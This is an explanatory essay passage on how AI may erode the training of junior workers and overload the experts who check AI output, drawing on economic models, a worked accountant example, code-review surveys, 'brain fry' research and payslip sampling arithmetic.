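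Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when firms would still train workers. They compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than about 2.72 times as much (the constant *e*), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

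A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained accountant produces work worth $100,000 a year. A junior works unpaid during training, can leave at any time to earn what her current skills are worth, and discounts future income at 20 percent a year. If the firm taught her everything at once, she would leave. It has to hold back enough that staying is always worthwhile, so the longer the training, the less she can know at the start. With a discount rate *r*, training that lasts *T* years earns the firm

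trained output × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*)

in today's money, before the cost of teaching. That is highest when *T* is 1 ÷ *r*, or five years here, and the junior then starts at 100,000 ÷ *e*, or about $37,000. AI that can only do work worth less than this doesn't affect the plan. More capable AI removes the early part of it, because the firm has no use for a junior who knows less than the software.

| Yearly value of the work AI can do alone | Trained accountant's yearly output | Ratio | Years of training | Junior's total value to the firm |
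|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $100,000 | 3.3 | 5.0 | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 | $89,000 |
| $50,000 | $150,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | $276,000 |

If teaching costs $120,000, the firm would still train in every case but the third. Falling below *e* has little effect at first, as the second row shows. The last row is the hopeful case, in which AI makes the trained accountant more productive as well. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

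The bargain is fragile because juniors can't pay for training in advance or reliably promise to pay later. Rayo's possible remedies include contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for some years after training, public grants or loans, and university courses that bring graduates above AI's level before they start work. All of these shift the cost of training away from the firm.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who pick up hard-to-explain skills by working beside an expert. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices learn from weaker experts instead. Output rises immediately, but skills can improve more slowly from one generation to the next. Job counts may miss this slowdown because it can happen even if just as many novices have jobs.

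The result reverses if AI saves so much supervision time that the best experts can take on more novices in total. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also helps. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like the harmful case, but no one has yet tracked which experts the displaced juniors ended up working with.

### A pool of 100 experts

The shortage would build slowly. Suppose a company has 100 experts, and each year 4 leave and 4 newly trained juniors replace them. If it cuts its junior intake by a fifth, only 3.2 juniors a year become experts, and after ten years it has 92 experts. But if training takes five years, juniors hired before the cut keep finishing at the old rate for the first five, and the company still has 96 experts after ten.

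| Junior intake, with five years of training | Experts after 10 years | Experts after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 100 |
| Cut by a fifth | 96 | 88 |
| Cut by half | 90 | 70 |
| Stopped | 80 | 40 |

A manager who looked at these numbers after five years would see no loss. Even if the manager noticed the problem in year ten and restored hiring at once, the pool would shrink to 92 by year 15, because the new recruits would still be in training. A cut of a fifth is roughly the size of the shortfall in young workers in the American payroll data, but that shortfall comes from comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs and may not reflect a cut in any one firm.

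The number of experts may matter less than how they learned. After ten years, 36 of the 96 would have finished their training during the decade. If a third of those 36 had mostly approved AI's work and couldn't do it themselves, the company would have only 84 people able to check it. One additional resignation a year would leave the company with ten fewer experts after the decade, a larger loss than the hiring cut causes.

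Employers are more optimistic about entry-level hiring. McKinsey reports a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to reduce it. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. If both answers are right, firms could hire many juniors and still end up with too few experts.

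One way to avoid this is to have juniors do, unaided, some of the work that AI can't yet do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) calls this "frontier apprenticeship" and points out that it lowers the quality of the firm's work in the meantime. A firm would accept lower quality now, and a competitor might hire the trained person later, which is Becker's problem again.

### The load on reviewers

Over the next few years, reviewers are more likely to struggle because AI produces so much than because colleagues have retired. Suppose 100 experts each spend five hours a week checking AI's work, and over ten years the amount of work doubles while the pool shrinks to 96. Each remaining expert would then spend about 10.4 hours a week checking, compared with 10 if nobody had left.

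Programmers are already dealing with this. At most software companies, a colleague reviews new code before it goes into the product. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The table shows the survey results for respondents who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding.

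| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Review focuses more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster is more common | 42% | 13% |

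The first row is good news, since people can leave small errors to software and think about whether the code does the right thing. The second row matters for the supply of experts, because juniors learn partly through review. One developer described being just a go-between for a junior colleague's AI. Only about 9 percent of the people Newman and colleagues emailed took part, so developers who were frustrated with reviewing may be overrepresented.

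AI seems to move effort from the person who makes something to the person who checks it. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a study that followed developers over time and found that they generally thought AI assistants reduced their mental load. The developers were judging their own coding, so they could be right even if their reviewers got more tired. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer takes on when nobody has explained or tested AI-written code. Their respondents would review AI-written code if a person had tested it, could answer questions about it and would maintain it. An office could ask the same of anyone who sends a colleague an AI-drafted report.

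The best-known evidence from other jobs is a survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies, reported in a *Harvard Business Review* article that Boston Consulting Group summarizes in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, according to Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026).

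Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of AI users had at some point felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity. Of these, 34 percent intended to quit, compared with 25 percent of other workers. They also made 39 percent more major mistakes, according to People Managing People's *There’s a Name for What’s Happening to Your Employees’ Judgment*.

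The survey doesn't show that checking AI causes any of this. A badly run department might cause the exhaustion, the mistakes and the desire to leave, as well as the excess of AI output to check. The 14 percent also includes people who felt this way only once. Still, the results fit what the programmers described, and they give an employer a reason to limit how much one person has to check. Fatigue was less common where managers provided training and support, and AI could reduce it by taking over repetitive tasks.

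### When managers adopt faster than the people who check

Leaders decide on deployment, and they use AI much more than the staff who have to check its output. A manager who drafts memos with AI every day may well conclude that it will save time on invoices too. She sees how quickly a draft invoice appears, but not the clerk comparing it with three purchase orders. One developer told Newman and colleagues, "Leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes," and complained that nobody counted the time for review.

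A slow adopter is also in a weak position to object. If a bookkeeper who rarely uses AI says that its entries are unreliable, her manager may attribute the complaint to her dislike of the tool. The manager could be right, but if the manager ignores her, the office loses her knowledge of the work.

Incentives can make this worse. Some employers now count AI use in performance reviews, while few people get credit for stopping a bad result. Another developer said of colleagues submitting code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Gaube and colleagues warn about overseers who have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A clerk in that position gives the required signature and takes the blame when something goes wrong.

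An employer could fix part of this cheaply. It could let checkers hold back a result until someone other than the manager who bought the system has looked at their objection, and it could record how often managers overrule them. Before buying a system, it could also have checkers try it on old cases and time them. The manager would learn how long checking takes, and the bookkeeper would get some practice with the tool before she had to judge its work.

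Fast adopters can't simply take over the checking. The workers most at risk of AI fatigue were those using several tools or overseeing several AI agents, who tend to be the enthusiasts.

### Better tools and specialist overseers

AI can also help with checking. At the software company, 78 percent of developers who answered the question said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. But developers who used AI to review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than others did, perhaps because they turned to AI when they had too much to review. Developers found AI more useful when their employer gave them proper resources for reviewing and made authors fix problems before asking for a review.

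Some companies want to drop human review. Newman and colleagues quote the software firm StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If AI systems become better than people at finding one another's mistakes, a shortage of human reviewers will matter less. The company would still need to check that the AI systems had become better, which today usually means comparing their work with an expert's.

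A few specialists could oversee a large volume of AI work by checking random samples. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 payslips a month and 2 percent are wrong. A specialist who checks 150 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, which is enough to start an investigation. But if only one payslip in 10,000 is wrong, the same sample has only a 1.5 percent chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits common errors in routine work much better than dismissals or medical diagnoses, where one missed mistake can ruin someone's life.

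The World Economic Forum article on oversight also calls for people who can explain a model to the elected officials responsible for governing it. Such a person might come from computer science and know little about payroll, but the specialist who samples payslips has to know what a correct one looks like, and would probably have learned that as a junior clerk. A company that had stopped training clerks would have to hire this specialist from a company that still trained them.
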